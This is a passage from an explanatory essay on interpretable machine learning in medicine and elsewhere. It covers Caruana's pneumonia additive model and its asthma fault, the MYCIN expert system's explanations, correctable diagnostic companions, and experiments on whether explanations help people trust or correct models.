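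After fitting the single curves, the program searches for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, bringing the total to 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients. The graph has wide error bars where the resulting curves differed.

They tested the model on the same split of 9,847 and 4,352 patients as the 1990s project. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. That dataset had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 features. The AUCs were:

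| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include the old neural network. A lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would give that network an AUC of about 0.86, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's abstract for a 2017 science meeting, describes the new additive model as equal to the best of the old networks. Much of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from its curves. Logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that doctors had drawn up, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges,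 its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The Ontario study describes explainable boosting machines as giving up accuracy for explainability. The pneumonia figures don't support this, though it is disputed whether readable models are generally less accurate.

### One patient before and after the correction

A clinician reads the model as a set of graphs, where higher means riskier and zero means average. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point. Pairs of variables appear as heat maps, and the one for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, possibly because many of them have had cancer since childhood.

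Suppose a 45-year-old woman with asthma has pneumonia, and the hospital sends home anyone with a risk below 5%. Her score for age comes from the published curve, and the baseline corresponds to a risk of 10%. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
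| Breathing rate | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Urea in the blood | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| White blood cells | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Age and cancer (pair) | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| **Total** | **−3.20** | **−2.80** | **−2.40** |
| **Risk of death** | **3.9%** | **5.7%** | **8.3%** |

The original model sends her home because she has asthma. Both corrections that Caruana and colleagues describe keep her in hospital. The simpler one is to delete the asthma term. The program centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. But deletion treats asthma as irrelevant, when it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

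The redrawn term fits medical knowledge better, but the +0.40 is somebody's judgement. It can't be estimated from the data, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

### Faults that nobody had noticed in the 1990s

The graphs also showed that the model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had missed both patterns. This is good evidence that understanding a model helps professionals correct it, and better evidence than the asthma rule alone, because reading the model revealed faults beyond the one already known.

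The heart-rate curve looked odd too, but this was because the hospitals' database had stored normal values as zero. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded rate was between 40 and 120, a range that covers nearly all healthy adults. Caruana and colleagues present this as a surprising discovery, but a note to a table in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-authored, had already explained that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Evidently, a graph can draw attention to a detail that people overlooked in a note.

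### Why test data would not have caught the asthma fault

The asthma term accurately described the patients in the records. Caruana points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given the care people normally get. The model is wrong only for deciding who gets that care. Testing it on more hospital patients would not reveal the problem, because those with asthma would also have had intensive care. Correcting the term could even lower the measured AUC, since the corrected model would overestimate how many patients with asthma die in hospital.

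The hospital must therefore trust the doctors over the data. That is reasonable for asthma, because the doctors have strong independent grounds for rejecting the pattern and can explain how it arose. But doctors who are allowed to overrule the data can also delete a true finding because it is unfamiliar, and Freitas's monotonicity constraints have the same problem. Reading the curve also won't reveal a fault if nobody knows the medicine well enough to be surprised by it.

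Some of the model's curves have more than one possible explanation. The risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they note that it may also be an artefact, since the error bars are wider there. They warn against interpreting any of the curves as causal. A curve shows how risk varies with a feature in a particular model, and its shape can change when developers add or remove other features.

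### When the fault is in another curve

A reader who spots a fault can't always remove it by editing one term. The pneumonia data include a count of each patient's existing diseases, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted, so asthma still affects the score after its own term is deleted. Wheezing also has its own term, which may carry part of the asthma effect because the two often occur together.

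Removing asthma from the data and retraining would probably be worse than editing its graph. The asthma patients' unusually low death rate would still be in the data, and the program could attribute more of it to wheezing or chronic lung disease. The fault would then be harder to find, because no graph would be labeled "asthma". This supports Caruana's advice to keep suspect features in the model, where people can see and edit them.

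Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest another remedy, adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. If the new feature accounts for the extra care, the asthma term will probably show the increased risk that doctors expect. This is better than correcting the term by hand, but the hospital must have recorded a suitable feature.

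There is also more than one way to draw the same model. Caruana gives the example of a model that computes 10x, which could be written as 5x + 5x or as 100x − 90x. The predictions are identical, but in the second form one term looks very harmful and the other protective. Something similar can happen between the curve for age and the pair terms that involve age. The program tries to put as much as possible into the single curves, which are easier to read. *BAM* (2026) proposes a simpler kind of additive model that restricts each pair term to an ellipse, on the grounds that complex shapes are hard to interpret intuitively.

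### A spike at age 38

The people who build models are often not doctors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find faults by reading such graphs. Caruana was a co-author, so this was partly a test by the method's own developers.

They used 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and planted faults in it. For a tenth of the high earners, for instance, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might with missing values. The predictions then had a sharp spike at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the results. Six used graphs from an additive model, and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

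Although the researchers asked directly about age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed suspicion about the spike. One user of the additive model noted that age 38 seemed to have the strongest effect and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three job categories were the same one under different names. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

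Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. When asked what the score axis on the single-feature graphs meant, 1.9% answered accurately and another 7.5% were partly accurate. Even so, about two-thirds rated the model ready for use. Some participants saw graphs with swapped labels that made the least important features appear the most important. They had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it.

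People in the survey read the graphs from additive models more accurately and with less effort than those from SHAP. Those with more experience in machine learning also read the graphs more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But neither the type of model nor the reader's experience was enough to make most people suspicious. Kaur and colleagues (2024) later cited several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted tools of this kind.

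Doctors reading a pneumonia model might do better, because they know the subject and their patients' lives depend on it. But people don't need special knowledge of incomes to find it odd that earnings jump at exactly 38. The asthma rule was unusually easy to catch because it was a short sentence that contradicted what any doctor knows. A bump in one of 56 graphs is easier to miss or explain away.

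### Additive models in recent medical research

Medical researchers now use explainable boosting machines for many kinds of prediction, often because they expect clinicians to accept them more readily. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (2026), on mental health care for Aboriginal women around childbirth, uses one for its predictive performance and clear explanations, and notes that some clinicians hesitate to use black-box models. Clinicians' acceptance is a sensible reason to choose a model, but it doesn't show whether they would find a fault by reading the graphs. Researchers could test this by planting a fault, as Kaur and colleagues did.

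Readers also need to know how the developers prepared the data. *Accuracy is not enough* (2025) compared an explainable boosting machine with four other models for recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in an emergency department. The models performed better after the researchers balanced the data by adding artificial cases of the rarer outcome. Balancing makes that outcome look more common than it is. Unless developers correct for this, the baseline is too high and a clinician can't treat the model's percentage as the patient's actual risk, even if every curve has the right shape.

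Researchers are still tempted to read the curves as causes. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026) applied the same additive formula to substances in patients' blood platelets. It used the explanations to find which substances best distinguish patients with sepsis, a task that suits such a model, and also to clarify what the substances contribute to the disease, which the curves alone cannot establish. A substance may have a steep curve because it drives sepsis, because sepsis produces it, or because of the treatment the patients were getting.

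## Medical advisers that doctors can question and correct

The pneumonia model's developers read and edited it before any doctor had to rely on it. An older idea is to let doctors question a program while it advises them. In the 1970s, computer scientists and physicians at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the bacteria. In a 1973 grant application quoted in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team aimed for a program that would give good advice, explain it to the doctor, and let specialists teach it new rules.

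### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. It did not learn its rules from patient records. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500.

The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked up the rules that could help establish its identity. If one of these required the bacterium's category, finding the category became a new goal, and the program looked up the rules for that. It asked the doctor for any fact it needed that no rule could supply, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

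Few medical rules are certain, so every conclusion had a certainty factor between −1 (disproved) and +1 (definite). One of Shortliffe's examples is a rule, with a strength of 0.8, that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and aerobic. Suppose the certainties of the three conditions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program multiplies the lowest by the strength of the rule, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the certainty of any condition were 0.2 or below, the program would not apply the rule.

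When two rules with certainties x and y support the same conclusion, the program combines them as x + y(1 − x). For example, a second rule with certainty 0.3 would raise a certainty of 0.48 to about 0.64.

A doctor can follow this arithmetic and still misunderstand the result. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most certainty factors combined the strength of the evidence with the harm of missing a disease. In burned patients, for example, the specialists gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Anyone who read its certainty factor as a probability would have overestimated how common it was.

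The combining formula had faults too. Ten weak rules of 0.3 each combine to give a certainty of 0.97. Early versions subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, so one contrary rule of 0.8 could reduce a certainty of 0.999 to 0.199. That was just under the threshold, so the program ignored a conclusion that eight or nine rules supported. Reading the rules one at a time would not have revealed this fault, since each could be sensible on its own. The team changed the formula in about 1977.

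### Asking WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The reply lists what has already been established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The reply ends with the rule's number, 37.

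When the doctor types WHY again, the program explains that it needs the category to find the organism's identity. She then types HOW, followed by the number of the statement that the organism is facultative. The program answers that rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she asks the same about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

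The program produced these replies from a record of the consultation, which it kept as a tree. Each goal had an entry showing whether the program had asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules had failed, and why. WHY moved up the tree to the goal that a question served, and HOW moved down to the evidence for a statement. All the rules used the same 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could also translate rules that the specialists added later into English.

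The explanations were faithful because the program printed the same rules it had just applied. If the doctor had entered the wrong Gram stain result, "You said so" would show her where the error came from, and she could change her answer. But if she disagreed with rule 37 itself, she had to leave any change to the specialists and engineers who maintained the program.

### A test of the advice without the explanations

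*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, seven from Stanford physicians, including five faculty specialists, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

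The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions favourably 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members' prescriptions and 30% for the student's. The student's prescriptions failed to cover a treatable pathogen in three of the ten cases, but MYCIN's always covered them.

MYCIN got 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member got 50, which supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. Some of the unfavourable ratings reflect disagreement among the evaluators. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, though they had also tried the program on several hundred others.

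The evaluators never saw an explanation, and no doctor used MYCIN to treat these patients. The study therefore measured the quality of the program's advice. It gives no evidence on whether doctors who could ask WHY and HOW would make better decisions.

### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a computer adviser. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with the university, and made up 41% of those who had received the questionnaire. They rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), including these:

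| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
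| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors about computer advisers, the ability to explain advice ranked first among 15 capabilities. They conclude that doctors will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate.

The ratings don't really show this. The doctors didn't demand a system that never makes mistakes, a standard no human colleague meets either. But nobody asked them to choose between a program that is right 90% of the time without explanations and one that is right 80% of the time with them. They were also predicting what they would want from a kind of program that few of them had probably used.

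The course may also have influenced the answers. Its lecturers were researchers developing such systems. Half the participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their average rating across all the demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, although the relative importance of the demands did not change.

Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Designing explanations to be persuasive is dangerous, because doctors may rely on the advice too much.

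### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

MYCIN gave good advice and had the feature that doctors rated highest, but no hospital used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the team did not attempt a clinical trial because it expected doctors to reject the program for mundane reasons.

Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many about laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. On a busy day, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. The medical experts who maintained the rules were also leaving Stanford, and funding was hard to get. After 1978, the team kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects. New antibiotics soon made its knowledge outdated.

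MYCIN also gave doctors little chance to take part. Because the program controlled the dialogue, a doctor who knew a crucial fact had to wait until the program asked for it. The team had chosen to work backwards from goals largely because this let the program ask short questions with one- or two-word answers, so it didn't have to understand free descriptions of patients.

The team took a different approach with its next system, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN put that form on a screen. They could enter most facts in any order or skip them, see a brief justification for each recommended dose, and change the recommendation. A session took five to seven minutes.

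If a doctor changed a dose, the program prompted her for a reason. Doctors objected to explaining minor changes, such as rounding a dose to fit an available pill size, so the team asked cancer specialists to define a range for each drug within which no reason was needed. The team also added a printer that produced the doctor's visit notes, which saved dictation and immediately made the system more attractive.

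Explanations may still be important, but this history counts against treating a lack of them as the main obstacle to adoption, since doctors could have understood MYCIN's advice perfectly and still not had an hour to spare for it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that the team had relied on intuition about the value of explanations, and could not have proved that value without controlled studies in a clinic.

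### A list of rules is not a medical reason

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students, but the project failed. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that the program could show students which rules it had used, but not why those rules were right.

One rule, for instance, was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The medical reason is that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so a student who asked why it had ruled out tetracycline would learn only that the patient was seven.

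The omission matters when a case is unusual. An expert who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. If a child had a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline could treat, a doctor might well accept the damage to the child's teeth. Someone who knew only the rule would have no basis for weighing that damage against the infection.

Clancey found that the order of the conditions also hid medical reasoning. Rule 543 concerns meningitis in patients who take corticosteroids. It checks first whether the infection is meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and only later whether the patient takes steroids. The specialist who wrote the rule chose this order, but the program had no record of why. The program tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which had no medical meaning, so a student could easily mistake the sequence of its questions for a diagnostic strategy.

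It is not obvious how much a justification should include. The tetracycline explanation could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, but that would help few doctors. Clancey suggests linking a rule to a general pattern that the reader already accepts. For example, steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Clancey wrote a program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis in this way, as steps in how an infection develops. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user.

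But a satisfying explanation can be false. Students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had already discredited this explanation, although the rule still worked.

MYCIN's explanations had the opposite weakness. They accurately showed the rules it used but not the medical reasons behind them. If its rules had included the rule about asthma and pneumonia, the WHY command would have displayed it accurately without indicating the danger. Clancey later wrote that an early printout titled "What Mycin Knows" should have described the rules as representations of what three particular doctors knew.

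### Learning from what a machine has learned

Adding a justification to each rule would have slowed down work that was already slow. Schmid (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the partial failure of expert systems mainly to the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts, who cannot put much of what they know into words. Machine learning avoids this difficulty by learning from examples. But then there may be no specialist who knows the reason for a rule, and people have to work out for themselves whether it makes sense.

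Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1988 to grade learning programs partly by what people can learn from them. A program meets his weak criterion if it performs better as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also output what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people who study those rules perform better than people who study only the data.

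This test is more demanding than asking whether people like a model or find it easy to read. A neural network that improves with training meets the weak criterion, and a program that prints rules meets the strong one, even if nobody can use those rules.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, made Michie's idea measurable. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as people's average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying the rules briefly, without looking at them again. The rules came from inductive logic programming, a method that learns relations between things. For example, it can learn that a parent of a parent is a grandparent.

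In the first experiment, comprehensibility depended on the complexity of the rules and on whether they contained concepts without meaningful names. Such names are a practical problem because these programs can invent intermediate concepts to shorten their rules. A program that was not given the concept "parent" might invent it and label it "p1", and a reader would have to work out what "p1" meant.

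The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Participants could not learn a relation by themselves from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the program's definition. So a machine can find something that people miss and teach it to them.

A program's explanations can also teach people badly. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people simple two-player games, with or without rules that a program had learned. Some rules helped people play significantly better than those who had learned alone, but others made them play significantly worse, even though the rules were explicit and the program had learned them to play well.

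Ai and colleagues explain the difference with two limits. Roughly, a rule must be simple enough for people to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. A correct rule that exceeds these limits can replace a cruder method that would have worked better for the user.

These experiments used small, artificial tasks, and a doctor can keep the program's output on the screen instead of memorising its rules. Still, the experiments show that a true and readable explanation can do harm, so explanations need to be tested for their effect on people's performance. Meeting Michie's criterion may also reduce overreliance, because a doctor who has learned enough to diagnose better unaided is more likely to notice when the program is wrong.

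### A companion that the expert can correct

In Michie's scheme, the machine teaches the person. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) proposes that the machine and the person teach each other. The paper's "transparent expert companion" explains its diagnosis to a medical expert, who can correct the explanation as well as the diagnosis. The paper calls this exchange "mutual explanations".

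Bruckert and colleagues' main example is a program that classifies colon tumours by how deeply they have grown, using microscope images of tissue. The class pT3 means that the tumour has passed through the muscle layer into the tissue beyond, which includes fat. Highlighting the tumour in an image doesn't explain this diagnosis well, because the diagnosis depends on where the tumour lies in relation to muscle and fat. They therefore use inductive logic programming, which can express such relations in rules that a computer can translate into sentences.

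The program learns its first rules from images labelled pT3, images from other classes, and background knowledge such as a definition of when one tissue "touches" another. Suppose, as an invented example, it learns that an image is pT3 if tumour tissue touches muscle. This rule is too broad, because it includes tumours that have reached the muscle without passing through it.

A pathologist now examines a new image of such a tumour, and the program classifies it as pT3. The exchange has these steps:

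1. She can accept the label or ask for an explanation. She asks.
2. The program traces the rule it applied and replies that the image is pT3 because tumour tissue touches muscle.
3. She can accept the explanation or correct it. She can object to it for this image, or add a constraint for the whole class: every rule for pT3 must require tumour tissue in the fat beyond the muscle.
4. The program learns a new model that satisfies the constraint, and uses it for the next image.

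In many interactive systems, the expert can only correct the label. Here, that correction would only establish that one image is not pT3, and the program might accommodate it by adding an odd exception to its rule. The constraint, by contrast, excludes every rule that ignores the fat.

Correcting the explanation is even more useful when the label is right. If the tumour in the next image has grown into the fat, the original rule gives the correct answer for a bad reason. A pathologist who saw only "pT3" would accept it, and the fault would remain. Schmid describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a source reference that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Its answers were correct on those photographs, so nobody could have found the problem by checking labels.

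Asking for corrections one case at a time also suits the way experts think. Bruckert and colleagues cite research finding that experts can more easily say why a particular example belongs to a diagnostic class than describe the whole class. MYCIN's specialists had to state general rules, whereas the pathologist only has to notice what is wrong in a single case. She faces the harder task again, though, when she turns her objection into a constraint for the whole class.

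A constraint also limits what the program can learn in future, so a mistaken one does more harm than a mistaken edit to one term in an additive model. Schmid notes that one expert may assign an image to pT3 and another to pT4, much as the evaluators of MYCIN disagreed about penicillin. If each pathologist can constrain the model, a hospital needs a way to settle such disagreements and should test every new model on old cases before using it.

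The design is less straightforward if a neural network makes the diagnosis. Bruckert and colleagues allow for this by training the rule-learning program on the network's labels. The rules are then only a post-hoc explanation. Constraining the rules improves them, but the network will keep making the same mistake unless its developers retrain it too.

### Evidence that correction helps

Bruckert and colleagues present a roadmap, supported by examples and earlier research on the separate parts. They do not report a trial comparing pathologists' diagnoses with and without the companion.

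The most direct evidence on correction comes from a task less serious than medicine. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built a program that sorts messages into folders, shows which words influenced each decision, and lets users change the importance of those words. Its users understood the program 52% better than users of a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

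That supports the idea that people can use explanations to repair a model. But ordinary users know what their own messages are about, so they can see at once when one is in the wrong folder. A pathologist may not learn for months, if ever, whether a diagnosis was right, and her colleagues may disagree with her correction.

Published evidence that letting doctors both question and correct a medical program improves their decisions is hard to find, even though the idea of questioning one is half a century old. A useful trial would give one group of pathologists only the program's label, a second group the label with an explanation, and a third group both of these and a way to correct the program. It would include images that the program labels wrongly and others that it labels correctly for a bad reason. The researchers would need to measure the accuracy of the pathologists' diagnoses as well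 as that of the corrected model, because people using a better model may still not know when to overrule it.

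## An experiment on whether people trust a model they can follow

Outside medicine, researchers have compared people who can see how a model works with people who can't. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States used a model to help estimate the selling prices of apartments. The researchers, all at Microsoft Research, registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to count as the test.

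### The same price with and without the formula

Because the model predicts a price rather than a class, people can rely on it to varying degrees. Someone who sees a prediction of $1.2 million can settle on an estimate of $1.1 million, whereas a doctor either refers a patient or doesn't.

The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

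For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet on Manhattan's Upper West Side, this gives $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000. The other version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, but gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights. The extra features barely improved its accuracy.

Participants saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature version of the model, with its weights shown or as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the two versions gave the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behavior between these four groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, a fifth group worked without a model.

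### Three things to measure

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through twelve new ones without feedback. For each apartment in the first two experiments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people could predict the model by the gap between a person's guess of the model's prediction and the actual prediction. They measured reliance by the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate. For example, if a participant guesses that the model will predict $800,000, the model predicts $1 million, and the participant then estimates $900,000, the first gap is $200,000 and the second is $100,000.

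To measure whether people corrected large errors, the researchers looked at the second gap again, but for two apartments on which the model was badly wrong, so a larger gap was better. They found the model's weak spot by reading the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom even if there is only one bedroom. One apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version valued it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had a single bathroom.

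### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

People who saw the two-feature formula were better than all the others at guessing what the model would predict, so the model was comprehensible to them in at least that sense.

On typical apartments, people shown the easier-to-understand model strayed about as far from its predictions as people shown the eight-feature black box. People would have done better by following the model more closely, because the model alone was more accurate than those who adjusted its predictions. Still, people with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than people without one.

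In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence that the model was right 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they did not rely on the model more when making their estimates, which would not have been clear from a questionnaire alone. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

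For the invented apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's absurd price than people who saw a black box. The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights were further from the real selling price. People without any model came closest to that price.

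The later experiments varied the conditions to find out why:

| Experiment | People recruited | Main change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the invented apartment's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; warning for half the participants | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

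The second experiment ruled out the possibility that Manhattan prices had confused people from elsewhere. In the third, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model's predictions. For example, someone who went from $900,000 to $1.1 million when the model predicted $1.3 million moved halfway. People moved about as far towards the two-feature formula as towards the eight-feature black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

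In a pilot for this experiment, people made their first estimates one apartment at a time, seeing the model in between. Those who saw the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the formula's weights and were using them. Donald Michie would have welcomed a model that people can learn from, but this formula overvalues bathrooms, and people who learn it also learn that error.

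### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload, because people busy with the weights may fail to notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind. People who could see the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and this guess pulled up their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price, which was a better starting point for their own estimate.

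The fourth experiment removed the guess. It also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, which the formula values at $1,140,000. For these two apartments, half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before. With the warning, estimates improved and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant.

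Anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole cause, because nobody in this experiment made one. The case for overload is weaker than the researchers suggest. Two weights and a constant are not much to take in, and the researchers had found no strong effect of the number of features on whether people caught the errors. The message also told participants what to do, which might have worked whatever the cause. Overload fits better with the first two experiments, where, on typical apartments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors.

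Before the first experiment, the researchers had also mentioned that people might follow a model more if they understand how it makes its predictions. Someone who can confirm that the sum comes to $1.5 million has checked only the arithmetic, but she may feel that she has checked the price.

The participants were lay people who earned a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50 and lost nothing if they were wrong. An estate agent might well have noticed that the three bathrooms were odd. The result also isn't evidence against reading a model to find its faults in advance. The researchers did that when they designed the odd apartments, much as Caruana and colleagues did with the pneumonia model. But a user working through one case after another isn't looking for faults in the same way.

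### Accuracy counts for more than reasons

All the groups with a model got about equally accurate predictions, so the apartment experiments don't show how explanations compare with accuracy as a source of trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both. They recruited 327 people to decide whether tweets were offensive, and 286 gave usable answers. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again while seeing a program's verdicts.

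The program was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. It gave no explanation, or highlighted four words in each tweet as its reasons. For some participants these were the words that had most influenced the program. When the researchers deleted everything else, the program nearly always gave the same verdict, so the explanation was faithful. Other participants saw four words picked at random. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about trust, with these average scores:

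| Explanation | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Faithful | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Random words | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Every version of a more accurate program scored at least as high on trust as any version of a less accurate one. Explanations never raised trust. Explanations made of random words lowered it for the program of middling accuracy, and both kinds of explanation lowered it for the most accurate one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected human reasons and were put off by statistical ones.

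Although the faithful explanations lowered people's stated trust, they also made people easier to mislead. When the best program was wrong about a tweet that people had judged correctly by themselves, those who saw faithful explanations switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw no explanations. These percentages are very uncertain, because each group had only about 30 people and each person had roughly one chance to be misled by the best program.

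The worst program was trained the same way as the best one but with the labels reversed, so it was just as predictable. Anyone who understood this could have done the opposite of what it advised and been right 97% of the time. But participants rated it much less predictable. They seem to have judged its predictability largely by how often they agreed with it.

### What the pooled studies show

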